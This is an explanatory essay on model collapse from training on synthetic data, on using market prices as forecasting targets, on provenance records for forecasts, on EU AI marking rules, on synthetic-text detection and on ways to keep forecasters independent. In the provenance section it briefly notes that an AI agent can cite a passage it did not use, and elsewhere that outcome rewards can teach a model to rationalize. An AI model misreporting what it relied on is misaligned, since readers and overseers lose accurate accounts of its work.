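Model collapse is the loss of accuracy and variety when developers train successive models on earlier models' outputs. The term comes from a 2023 preprint. Nature published the first demonstration under that name, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues), in July 2024. They proved that when one repeatedly fits a normal distribution to a fixed number of samples from the previous fit, its spread shrinks to zero with probability 1. They then looked for the same effect in a language model.

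The researchers started with OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each block of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) from the articles and had it generate the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, and each later model on the output of the one before it. They tested the models on real articles by measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. It rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations were trained without any original data, but only slightly when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original.

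Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, which fits the disappearance of rare events. They also produced some text that the first model would almost never have generated. By the fifth generation, a prompt about church towers led to a passage about something translated into more than 100 languages.

The experiment is convincing about the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect depends on the method. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so leaves out unusual ones. Developers are also unlikely to throw away all their real data each time they train a new model.

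### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, made that objection and tested what happens when synthetic data accumulate alongside the original data. Their mathematical model is a linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of *d* inputs. The first generation learns from *T* real examples whose answers contain random noise of variance σ². Each fitted model then produces *T* new answers with fresh noise. If these replace the old data, the expected squared error after *n* generations is

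σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*.

If developers keep all the data, it is

σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²).

The sum never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64). Generation *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the fitted model by 1/*i* as much, and squaring this gives 1/*i*². The researchers also considered replacing all the old data with a larger and larger synthetic dataset, which gives 1/*i* instead of 1/*i*². The table shows the error as a multiple of the first generation's.

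| Generation | Replace, same amount | Replace, growing amount | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained on short children's stories. Each generation got worse when model-written stories replaced the original ones, but results were equal or better when the originals were kept. Models that generated molecular structures behaved similarly. With images of faces, error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the language experiments show that a fixed starting dataset can stabilize training even if people didn't write it.

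Even when the error stays bounded, a lot of data can still be wasted. After 100 generations, the model trained on the data from every generation has 100 times as many examples as the first model, yet its error is 63% higher. If all those examples had been real, its error would have been less than a hundredth of the first model's.

### When more data stops helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied that waste. They assumed that a fixed share *p* of the training examples comes from a source that is systematically wrong, and asked what happens as the dataset grows. For linear regression with many more examples (*n*) than inputs (*d*), the error is approximately

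σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²,

where *c*² is the average squared gap between the synthetic source's answers and the correct ones. More data reduces the first term but leaves the second unchanged. The reason is simple: a model that learns from the mixture learns its average, which is wrong by *p* times the source's error. If 10% of the targets for mergers like the one in the example are 30 percentage points too high, the model's forecasts will be 3 points too high however many mergers it sees.

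According to the abstract, collapse can occur when as little as 1% of the data is synthetic. The error does stop falling as examples are added, but the remaining error may be tiny. With 100 inputs, σ² = 1 and *c*² = 1, a 10% synthetic share leaves an error of 0.01, which equals the ordinary error at 10,000 examples. A 1% share leaves an error of 0.0001, which the ordinary error reaches only at a million examples.

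The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because error can stop growing without continuing to fall. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that the synthetic source's mistakes come from random noise in earlier fits, and ask whether the error keeps growing. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a lasting mistake and ask whether the error keeps falling. For forecasts, the lasting mistake seems the more relevant assumption, because a misread filing or a weakness shared among models biases many forecasts in the same direction.

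In Dohmatob and colleagues' theoretical model, giving synthetic examples less weight helps only to a point. If the examples are badly wrong and real data are plentiful, the best weight is close to zero. Developers can reduce the weight only if they know which examples are synthetic, which is one reason to record where data came from. When the researchers mixed synthetic stories into the training data of a 124-million-parameter language model, the model improved more slowly as the dataset grew. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment did not show that.

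### Larger tests and more general theory

The most extensive test so far of training on synthetic text, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), found both benefits and harm. The researchers trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. Some of the synthetic texts were rewritten web pages, and others were textbook chapters that a model wrote from a few keywords or an outline.

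When the training budget was large, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy as models trained on web text alone, with five to ten times less training. Training on rewritten pages alone did not produce this gain. Textbook chapters gave notably worse results than web text, both alone and as two-thirds of a mixture, but a mixture with one-third textbooks eventually helped. A likely explanation is that a rewritten page keeps information from a real document, whereas a textbook chapter depends much more on what the model that wrote it had already learned. Using a larger model to write the texts did not reliably make them better.

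This was a single round of training, so it can't show what happens over generations. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues repeatedly trained existing models further on new text, which is closer to how developers update them. Accuracy fell consistently when most of the data was synthetic, and selecting better synthetic texts only partly reduced the decline.

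Newer theoretical results are more encouraging when training data keep including real data. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) drops the assumptions that data follow a simple distribution and that models are linear. It proves that repeated training on a mix of real and generated data still converges on the truth, though the share of real data in each round can limit how fast. The proof applies to models flexible enough to learn any distribution, an ideal that real models only approximate.

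Models learn from one another's output as well as their own. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network with an arrow from each model to those that learn from its output. Some sources are stable, meaning they never change, such as a fixed collection of real data. A model that learns only from itself has no connection to a stable source, and its errors build up. In one of the paper's examples, a second model learns from both that model and a stable source, and it collapses too, so one good source does not protect a model from a bad one. But a model can safely learn from others if each of them has its own path back to a stable source.

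In this theory, an old forecasting model that nobody updates would count as "stable" even if its forecasts were wrong. Training newer models on those forecasts would keep errors from growing without limit, but the newer models could still reproduce the old model's mistakes.

### Checking synthetic data first

Developers often filter synthetic data before training on it. They may run generated code to see whether it works, or have another model grade generated answers. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a verifier that accepts or rejects each example. In one experiment, a model learned to draw digits from 500 real images, then was retrained 40 times on its own drawings. Its digits degenerated without a verifier, but with one they came to look comparable to those of a model trained on 60,000 real images.

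The improvement comes from information the verifier already had. Yi and colleagues proved for linear regression that repeated filtering eventually brings the model to the centre of the verifier's beliefs. A stricter verifier changes how quickly this happens but not where the model ends up. If the verifier is biased, the early gains stop and may reverse.

A developer might reject any synthetic merger forecast more than ten points from the market price. This filter would remove some absurd answers, but it would also remove a 40% forecast based on the filing when the price is 70%. If the market is wrong, repeated training on the remaining forecasts would pull the model towards the same mistake. Outcomes would be a better check, but they are not available for events that have yet to happen.

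Even a perfect verifier needs careful use. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026), the verifier compares each synthetic answer with the correct one and accepts it if the error is below a threshold. A lower threshold leaves fewer examples, and when retraining changes only some of a model's parameters, lowering the threshold can first reduce the retrained model's error and then increase it. Sheen and Zhou also found that adding some randomness to the generated answers can help, because if a model's answers hardly vary, the verifier mostly accepts cases the model already handles well, which teach it little.

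### Market prices as training targets

Training a forecaster on market prices is practical because prices are available before the outcome and are less affected by luck than the outcome is. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* justifies this partly by the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect available information. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument suggests that prices can reflect that information only in part.

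The effect of a price on training is easy to calculate if the model's loss is squared error. Its best answer is the average target in cases that look the same to it. Suppose the target gives weight α to the market price and 1 − α to the outcome. If the real chance is *q* and the average price in such cases is *m*, the model learns

*q* + α(*m* − *q*).

If traders regularly misread one type of filing, a model trained only on prices (α = 1) will learn the same error. Averaging does not remove the error, because the prices share it, and scoring the model against prices will not reveal it.

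If *N* similar cases each have a real chance *q* of happening, their average outcome estimates *q* with an expected squared error of *q*(1 − *q*)/*N*. This is smaller than the squared error of the average price, *m*, when *N* exceeds *q*(1 − *q*)/(*m* − *q*)². The table uses a real chance of 40% and assumes that all the prices share the same error.

| Shared error in the prices | Cases needed for outcomes to be the better target |
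|---|---|
| 30 percentage points | 3 |
| 5 percentage points | 97 |
| 1 percentage point | About 2,400 |

Few real questions closely resemble thousands of others, so a good price may well be the better target. That reverses very quickly when the prices share a large error, but developers who see only the prices can't tell whether they do.

Several researchers therefore combine the two. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) trains a model on real takeovers. Its targets give the market-implied probability a weight of 0.3 when a deal is announced, and the weight falls to zero as the deal nears resolution. The price comes from a week after the forecast date, which gives traders some time to react to news. In the merger example, if the price a week later was still 70%, an initial weight of 0.3 would teach the model to answer 49%, which is far better than 70% but still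 leaves nine points of the error.

Another method keeps the model closer to the market. According to Lee and colleagues, Halawi and colleagues (2024) counted a forecast as correct if it lay within 15 percentage points of the market price, on the side of the actual outcome. With a price of 60% and an outcome of yes, any answer from 60% to 75% counted. This discourages a model from jumping to 0% or 100% because of one outcome. But it would also have rejected 40%, the best answer in the merger example. At a price of 70%, the accepted range is 70–85% if the regulator approves and 55–70% if it refuses.

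Lee and colleagues suggest a more flexible version that rewards the model for accuracy and penalizes it for moving away from the market price. Developers could reduce the penalty in markets with few participants, where prices are noisier. This is sensible, but developers could not tell from the size of a market that the participants had all read the same mistaken article.

Training on outcomes alone avoids learning the market's errors directly, but it hasn't yet made market prices unnecessary. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model on about 100,000 questions and tested it on 1,265 Polymarket questions. Combining seven of its answers gave a Brier score of 0.190, compared with about 0.215 before training and 0.151 for the market. Lee and colleagues note that outcome-trained models still made money in simulated betting, but warn that prolonged training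 on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% and 100%.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* raises a related concern that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalize what happened, because the outcome is weak evidence of which search or argument was useful. *FutureWorld* (2026) tries to improve both the search and the final answer by letting a model look for evidence on open questions and rewarding it when they resolve. This seems to suit the merger problem better than training on a fixed packet of articles, because the model could learn that checking an original filing improves its forecasts. However, the model can't be rewarded until the questions resolve, which limits how quickly it can learn.

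Forecasters trained on market prices may also change the prices used to train later forecasters. In Shimao's simulated markets, prices revealed less private news after investors retrained their models on prices that AI trading had already affected. Wu and colleagues' network suggests that limiting the damage requires the traders behind those prices to have some connection to evidence or outcomes. Adding more of their trades to the training data does not supply that connection if they mostly run models trained on earlier prices.

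### Weather models and a reconstructed past

AI weather forecasting shows that training on another model's output can work very well. The record of past weather is incomplete because much of the atmosphere has no instruments in it. Weather centres fill the gaps with a reanalysis, which blends observations with short forecasts from a physical model. The best-known reanalysis, ERA5, comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and has grid points about 30 kilometres apart.

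In its simplest form, the blend is

recorded value = *f* + *k*(*y* − *f*),

where *f* is the short forecast, *y* is the observation and *k* is the weight on the observation, between 0 and 1. Suppose the physical model runs 2°C too warm over some region. With accurate observations and *k* = 0.5, the record will be 1°C too warm, and with no observations it will be 2°C too warm. An AI model trained on the record will learn this error, and a test against the same record will not detect it.

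*Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on 39 years of ERA5, beat the European centre's main single forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. The researchers scored GraphCast's forecasts against ERA5 and the centre's forecasts against the centre's own estimates of current conditions, so each set of forecasts was compared with a reference related to the model that made the forecasts. They left out rainfall because ERA5's rainfall data has known biases.

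GraphCast could do so well because observations constantly correct ERA5. A market price gets similar corrections only when somebody finds new evidence and trades on it. ERA5 is less accurate on extremes because its grid is too coarse to capture the strongest winds near the centre of a hurricane. Models that learn from it therefore tend to underestimate the strength of intense storms.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all hurricanes and typhoons of categories 3 to 5 from the training data of a weather model called FourCastNet. The resulting model forecast global weather about as accurately as a version trained on all the data, but it could not accurately forecast category 5 storms.

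## Recording where a forecast came from

Many of the errors described so far would be easier to correct if each forecast came with a record of what went into it. Developers could leave out training targets that came from a bad price, and readers could check whether two matching forecasts had the same source. Science, photography and banking already have such records, but people designed them for other purposes, and they usually omit something a reader needs to avoid double counting.

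### Five forecasts and one market price

Suppose approval and refusal of the merger start out equally likely, and a reader collects five forecasts. Forecaster A copies the market price of 70%. B combines the same price with an interview with a lawyer, whose opinion counts as 2-to-1 evidence for approval, and reports 82%. C, D and E ignore the market and rely on a customer survey, sales data and a former official. Each arrow below runs from a source to a number that depends on it.

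```
Misread article ────┐
                    ├──> Market price, 70% ──┬──> A, 70%
Traders' other      │                        │
evidence ───────────┘                        └──> B, 82% <── Lawyer

Customer survey ────────────────────────────────> C, 40%
Sales data ─────────────────────────────────────> D, 60%
Former official ────────────────────────────────> E, 60%
```

A reader who takes the forecasts as independent multiplies all five odds:

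7/3 × 14/3 × 2/3 × 3/2 × 3/2 = 49/3.

That is a probability of 94%, but it includes the market price twice, once through A and once through B. Counting the price once gives

7/3 × 2 × 2/3 × 3/2 × 3/2 = 7,

or 87.5%. The graph also shows that the price depends on the misread article. The article raised the price from 40 to 70 cents, which multiplied the odds of approval by 3.5, so a reader who learns of the mistake can divide by 3.5.

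| How the reader combines the forecasts | Odds of approval | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies all five | 49 to 3 | 94% |
| Counts the market price once | 7 to 1 | 87.5% |
| Also removes the article's effect | 2 to 1 | 67% |

Removing the article changes the answer more than removing the duplicate price does. If the record listed only "market price, 70%", it would be possible to remove the duplicate price but not the article.

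### What the record has to contain

The table shows what a record for forecast B would need.

| Item | Entry for forecast B | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the forecast and of each input | Price at 09:00, forecast at 09:20 | The reader can't tell whether the forecast came before a correction |
| Model, version and instructions | The model's name and release, and its prompt | Two runs of one model look like two forecasters |
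| Documents read, with their original sources | Notes of the lawyer's interview | Two reports of one interview look like two interviews |
| Prices and forecasts seen | Market price, 70% | The reader counts the price again |
| Starting probability | 50% | The reader counts the starting point once per forecast |
| Value before and after seeing the price | 67%, then 82% | The reader can't tell what B added |
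| Method of combining the inputs | Multiplied the odds | The reader can't undo the combination |

A reader combining several forecasts can easily forget that each one already includes the starting probability. If regulators approve one such merger in five, forecasters who have learned nothing else will each report 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying the odds from five of those reports gives 1 to 1,024, although nobody has any evidence against this merger. The reader should divide each forecast's odds by the starting odds, multiply the results together, and then multiply by the starting odds once.

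How forecasters combine estimates matters because they don't all multiply odds. Suppose B had averaged the lawyer's 67% with the market's 70% and reported 68%. A reader who assumed multiplication would divide B's odds by the market's and wrongly conclude that the lawyer slightly favoured refusal. If the lawyer's 67% were on record, the reader wouldn't need to reconstruct it.

To get a forecast that the market price hasn't influenced, a developer can have the system do its research and state a probability before it sees the price. This adds little compute, whereas running the whole system twice, with and without the price, roughly doubles it. If the price is in the prompt from the start, asking the model afterwards what it would have said without it only produces another guess.

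### How existing records compare

PROV is a general model for describing how data came about. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published it in 2013. C2PA content credentials are signed notes attached to media files. Agent traces are logs of what an AI agent read and did. Data lineage is a bank's record of how it produced the figures in its reports.

| Item | PROV | C2PA | Agent trace | Data lineage |
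|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what produced the number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Documents and prices used | Yes | Earlier files, if listed | Yes, if logged | Yes, back to the source system |
| Value before and after seeing a price | Needs an extension | Needs an extension | If the agent states both | Not normally |
| Method of combination | Needs an extension | Needs an extension | Partly | Yes |
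| Whether the evidence supports the number | No | No | Only as a judgement | No |

PROV can represent the five-forecast graph almost directly. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) describes PROV's three core classes as entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible). The market price and the interview notes would be entities, B's forecasting run would be an activity that used both, and the 82% would be an entity that the run generated. PROV also has specific link types for quotations and primary sources. It has no standard field for how far the price moved the forecast, but developers can add one. *PROV-AGENT* extends the model to AI agents because earlier extensions for software agents predate workflows built around LLMs.

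A link showing that an agent used a document does not show that the document supports the agent's answer. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing LLM agents and distinguished what influences an answer from what supports it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. Of the nine types of link they propose, two have no equivalent in PROV. One connects evidence to a claim it supports, and the other connects contents that contradict each other.

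These links also differ in reliability. Software can log that an agent opened the merger filing. Researchers have to infer whether the filing changed the forecast, for example by running the agent again without it. The least reliable links are those the agent reports itself, since a model can cite a passage it didn't use. A forecaster's written explanation is therefore useful for checking arguments, but it is weak evidence that the forecast wasn't copied.

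Wang and colleagues also found that none of the tracing systems they reviewed was described as protecting its log from later changes. They chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed systems that do. One known method is to add to each log entry a fingerprint of the previous entry, which is a short code computed from its contents. Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint, so someone else who holds a copy of the latest one can detect the change. B could use such a log to prove that it had recorded 67% by 09:10, but not that it had done so without first looking at the price.

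Banks have had to address a similar problem since the 2008 financial crisis, when many could not quickly add up their exposure to a failing company. In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published principles for risk data, known as BCBS 239. Under these principles, large banks should document how they combine data and reconcile the results with their sources. Supervisors now commonly expect banks to keep a record, called data lineage, that lets them trace a figure in a risk report back to the system where it originated. For a market price, that record would normally end at the exchange or data supplier.

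The banks' experience suggests that good records are hard to keep even when regulators demand them. The largest banks were supposed to meet the principles by January 2016, but the Basel Committee found in a review published in 2023 that only two of 31 fully met all of them. Those banks mostly had to trace data through their own systems, whereas a forecast may pass through a market, a news site and several companies' models, whose operators are not accountable to the final reader.

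### Proving who issued a number

C2PA credentials use a digital signature. The issuer computes a fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file came from that issuer and hasn't changed. The AI company Anthropic attaches these credentials to supported files that its Claude models produce, such as images. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the credential records only that Claude made or processed the file. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, but adoption was uneven.

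An exchange could sign its prices in the same way. A signature on the merger price would prove that the contract traded at 70 cents and that nobody had altered the figure in transit. The signature would be just as valid after the misread article as before. Binance's 65-cent price for USDe would also have passed such a check, because it did come from Binance.

Proof of who issued a message does help against impersonation. The hackers who posted a false tweet about the White House from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013 could not have signed it with a key kept outside that account, unless they had stolen the key too.

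For the false tariff headline of April 2025, a chain of sources would have been more useful than signatures, which would only have confirmed that Reuters and CNBC really published it. C2PA credentials can record part of that chain by listing earlier files as "ingredients" of a new one. But the list shows only which files someone used, so a reader would still have to judge whether the first one contained any evidence.

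### What the EU's marking duty covers

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a way that software can detect. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the duty began on 2 August 2026, but that systems already on the market had until 2 December. Jonniaux (2026), in *AI Act*, reported that the later date applied to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover.

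The duty would add very little to the merger pipeline. The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) exclude short sequences of numbers, so neither the AI forecaster's 72% nor the averaging system's 71% would need a mark. The duty also wouldn't apply to the trading program's orders, because they aren't meant for people to read. Messages that pass only between machines would be exempt too, as would output that "merely reproduces existing content", which seems to include a market price that an AI passes on unchanged.

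The analyst's report would need a machine-readable mark if an AI wrote it, but the mark would show only that AI was involved. Under the guidelines, providers are "not required to record or keep a full provenance chain", and they shouldn't process information about the content's creator in order to mark it. These limits make sense for a law meant to help people recognise AI-generated content, but they also allow a company to comply fully without telling readers which forecasts its system copied.

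The European Commission also supports a voluntary code of practice that helps companies meet the duty, and says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Anthropic signed it and is adding a watermark to text from new Claude models. When several next words would work equally well, the watermarking method uses a secret key and the preceding words to choose one. Someone with the key can then calculate how likely it is that Claude wrote a passage.

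Watermarking doesn't work for a bare number. A single choice between 71 and 72 would match the watermark key about half the time by chance, so reliable detection requires many choices. Anthropic says that detection works poorly on short samples and that factual passages contain fewer such choices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) relays a co-chair's account that the code's drafters set a short-text threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Ordinary readers may not be able to check longer reports either, because the code, according to the law firm PLMJ, restricts watermark detection in free-form text to specialists.

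### What even a good record leaves out

When an LLM answers "about 70%" without searching, it draws on knowledge stored in its parameters, and nobody can list the documents behind that answer. Some may have contained other people's forecasts. Recording the model's version and training cutoff date helps a little. If the merger question opened in January and the training data ends the previous December, the model can't have memorized a price for that question, though it may have learned mistaken ideas about mergers in general.

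Web pages cause a similar problem when they repeat a forecast without naming it. A journalist who has seen the market price might write that approval "looks likely". An AI forecaster that reads the article and then looks up the price will record two sources, although the article added no new information. The CNBC articles that pointed to Kalshi markets are easier to handle because their dependence on a price is visible.

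No one can split a price into its traders' reasons either, because an exchange can list every trade but not what each trader had read. The corrected figure of 87.5% is right only if the price doesn't already include the lawyer's opinion. If he had already advised traders and the price fully reflected his opinion, the correct odds would be 3.5 to 1, or 78%. The reader knows about the misread article only because this example is invented. In a real market, the reader could see that the price jumped after an article appeared, but would have to guess how much of the rise the article caused.

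Records can also go missing. A screenshot or a retyped number does not carry the original file's credential, and Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes its watermark. Someone can also fake a record by listing documents they never read. A signature would at least show who made the false claim, which may deter people with a reputation to protect.

Many forecasters have good reasons to withhold their sources. A trader who has paid for research would lose money by publishing it, and a former official who gave a forecaster information may have asked for anonymity. Forecasters who copy others also have a reason to stay silent, so readers can't tell from a missing record whether a forecast was copied.

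Publishing fingerprints of documents instead of the documents is a partial solution. If B and E list the same fingerprint, a reader can tell, without seeing the file, that both used it. But changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, so two copies of a news article with different page layouts would look unrelated. Fingerprints also let anyone with a copy of a confidential document check whether a forecaster used it.

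### Detecting synthetic text without records

When records are missing, developers can look for statistical signs that a machine wrote their training data. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs no access to the model that wrote the text. The detector measures the variety of vocabulary, how quickly rare phrases become rarer, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable a document is. It then calculates how far these measurements are from those of a sample of human writing.

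They tested the detector on text from four small models and scored it with three models, leaving out any related to the one that wrote the text. The detector rated a randomly chosen synthetic document as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 82% to 96% of the time, depending on which model wrote it. Guessing would give 50%. The results are encouraging but very rough, because each test used only 12 documents of each kind and repeated runs differed by 5 to 15 percentage points. The largest model had 135 million parameters, so the test gives little evidence of how the detector would perform on text from current systems.

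A developer also needs a threshold for rejecting documents. Myakala and colleagues wanted one that would wrongly flag 5% of clean documents. They first set it using the 15 documents they had used to define normal writing, then using 100 separate ones.

| Type of clean text | Wrongly flagged, first threshold | Wrongly flagged, second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| General web prose | 10.0% | 4.4% |
| News | 0% | 5.6% |
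| Encyclopedic, legal and clinical (each) | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Source code | 7.8% | 6.7% |

The improvement shows that careful calibration matters, particularly for repetitive writing. It doesn't establish error rates for real legal or clinical records, because all the examples except the source code came from templates.

Even a 5% error rate is a problem when synthetic text is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 documents are synthetic and a detector catches 80% of them. It would flag 800 synthetic documents and 4,950 genuine ones, so about six out of seven flagged documents would be genuine. Deleting them could remove the rare cases that protect a model from collapse. After Myakala and colleagues removed the most suspicious 75% of a collection in a small test, the retrained model recalled two fewer of eight facts than before. The synthetic text had done no measurable harm in that test, so the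 detector had no loss to repair.

The detector is also slow. On one processor core, screening a billion tokens would take about five to ten months. Using the three language models only on borderline documents cut the work by 62%. Graphics processors would probably be much faster, but the researchers had none to test.

A better detector still wouldn't find most copied forecasts, because people can retype an AI's forecast, and some AI forecasts report original research. When a forecast is only a number, the most direct check is to compare it with past prices, as researchers did with GPT-4.5. But matches on round numbers are weak evidence of copying, and a search for exact matches would miss the AI forecaster that changed the merger market's 70% to 72%.

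## Keeping forecasters independent

Records of a forecast's origin help people correct double counting. Other safeguards are meant to keep forecasters from copying each other, or to limit the damage when a program acts on a copied number. Most of these safeguards reduce accuracy, take time or cost money.

### Hiding the crowd's forecast

The simplest way to stop a forecaster from copying a number is to hide it until the forecaster has answered. In its first bot tournament, in 2024, Metaculus hid the crowd forecast for the full 24 hours that each question was open. In early 2025, some of the bots' questions also appeared in tournaments for people. Wilson and Bash, who work at Metaculus, write that they hid those human forecasts from the bots. They also scored forecasts as they stood when the crowd forecast became visible, so copying it afterwards could not have improved a bot's score.

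Bots may still find other forecasts to copy. Dhawka and colleagues note that tournament bots post their forecasts and reasoning as public comments, which rivals can read. Prediction markets also cover many of the same events. *AIA Forecaster* therefore blocked the largest markets' websites when testing its system without market prices, though a news article that quotes a price could get past such a block.

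Hiding forecasts also doesn't prevent errors that come from shared evidence. The template that tournament bot builders start from gets its news from a single service, so two bots that have never seen each other's answers may still rely on the same mistaken article.

Hiding another forecaster's number from an AI system makes the system less accurate when that number is good. In *AIA Forecaster*, hiding the market price worsened the system's Brier score by 0.010 when search was on.

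### Sealing a forecast before showing the price

A system can avoid much of that loss by forecasting once before it sees the price and again afterwards. Other forecasters can use the first forecast as independent evidence, while the system's owner acts on the second.

In the merger example, a system that had read the filing would seal a forecast of 40%. If it then gave the 70% market price most of the weight, it might revise its answer to 61%. Someone who saw only the 61% would think the system roughly agreed with the market, but someone who also saw the sealed 40% would know it had found a reason to disagree.

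The system can publish a cryptographic hash of its first forecast so that it can later prove it did not change the forecast. A forecast in whole percentage points has only 101 possible values, so anyone could hash them all and find the match. To prevent this, the system should add a long random string to the forecast before hashing it, and reveal both afterwards.

Sealing a model's forecast doesn't ensure that the model hadn't already seen the market price, unless someone controls what it can read before it answers. That control is easy for a platform that owns the crowd forecast and much harder when the price is public. Sealing may also make a model more likely to stick with its first answer when the price is more accurate.

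### Letting early forecasters act on their own evidence

When forecasters answer one after another, organizers can hide earlier answers from only the first few, so that the rest can still use the information in those answers. Sgroi (2000), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, studied the effects of making some people, called "guinea pigs", decide early.

The earlier cascade model gives an idea of the benefit of independence. Suppose each private signal is right 70% of the time, and forecasters follow their own signal when the evidence is tied. The table shows what happens if some of them have to answer before seeing anyone else's forecast.

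| Forecasters who answer alone first | Chance that later forecasters settle on the wrong side |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| 5 | 9.9% |
| 10 | 6.3% |
| 20 | 2.2% |

If the first ten forecasters can't see each other's calls, each is right 70% of the time. In an ordinary sequence, they would average about 80%, because most of them could learn from earlier calls, so keeping them independent loses about one correct call in total. Each later forecaster is then eight or nine percentage points more likely to be right, and the group has made up the loss by the eleventh later forecaster. In a line of 100, about seven more forecasters would be right on average than in an ordinary sequence.

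The guinea pigs must answer without seeing other forecasts, and the benefit goes to others, so a forecaster who could choose would rather wait. Sgroi suggests that companies' promotions can address this problem. An introductory discount, for example, pays the first customers to try a product before they know what others think of it. Someone who runs a group of AI agents can simply tell ten of them to answer first. But if all ten run the same model and read the same article, they may contribute little more evidence than one.

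Early agents can also share their evidence instead of their conclusions. In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024) designed agents in which an LLM reduces a text, such as a product review, to a simple observation. A separate program then updates a probability and chooses an answer. The paper proves that a sequence of these agents eventually herds, even if the agents share a limited number of private observations.

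To delay this, the early agents first publish their observations and only later switch to giving answers. Jain and Krishnamurthy showed that, under certain assumptions, the best time to switch is when the group's belief crosses a threshold. Sharing for longer improves the estimate but gives up more privacy and delays the decision. *Identifying Hate Speech Peddlers in Online Platforms* (2024), which takes the same approach, describes agents that share this way as acting "benevolently". Agents with different owners may need to be paid to share, a case Jain and Krishnamurthy also cover.

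They report that the method worked in tests on hate speech and product quality. But these agents herd because the program attached to the LLM follows the rules of the cascade model, so the proof doesn't show that an LLM making its own decisions would herd in the same way or benefit as much from the delay.

### Combining forecasts when their overlap is unknown

If records show what two forecasts have in common, a reader can count the shared part once. Without records, the reader needs a rule that is safe for any amount of overlap. In 1997, Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed such a rule, called covariance intersection, for networks of sensors that pass estimates around with no way to tell which ones have already been used.

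Suppose two forecasts, *a* and *b*, have error variances *A* and *B*. The combined forecast *c* and its variance *C* are

1/*C* = *ω*/*A* + (1 − *ω*)/*B*

*c* = *C* × [*ωa*/*A* + (1 − *ω*)*b*/*B*].

The weight *ω* lies between 0 and 1 and is usually chosen to make *C* as small as possible. The standard rule for independent forecasts is the same except that it gives both forecasts full weight. Here the weights add up to 1, so shared evidence is counted only once.

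Suppose one system predicts that the regulator will take 100 days to decide and another predicts 110, each with a standard error of 10 days. The standard rule and covariance intersection both give a combined forecast of 105 days. The standard rule gives a standard error of 7.1 days, which is correct if the forecasts are independent. Covariance intersection gives 10 days, which doesn't understate the error even if both systems relied on the same article.

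If the second system's standard error were 20 days, *C* would be smallest at *ω* = 1, which gives that system no weight. For a single quantity, the rule never gives a smaller error than that of the better forecast. It is more useful when the forecasts cover several quantities and each forecaster is more accurate on a different one. If one forecaster has error variances of 1 for inflation and 4 for unemployment, and another has the reverse, equal weights give an error variance of 1.6 for both quantities.

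A version for probabilities raises one forecast's odds to the power *ω* and the other's to the power 1 − *ω*, then multiplies the results. The table applies it to two forecasts from the previous section. Forecaster A copied the market price of 70%, and Forecaster B combined the same price with a lawyer's opinion to get 82%.

| Method | Odds of approval | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the two odds | 10.9 to 1 | 92% |
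| Covariance intersection, equal weights | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| Use the records to count the price once | 4.7 to 1 | 82% |

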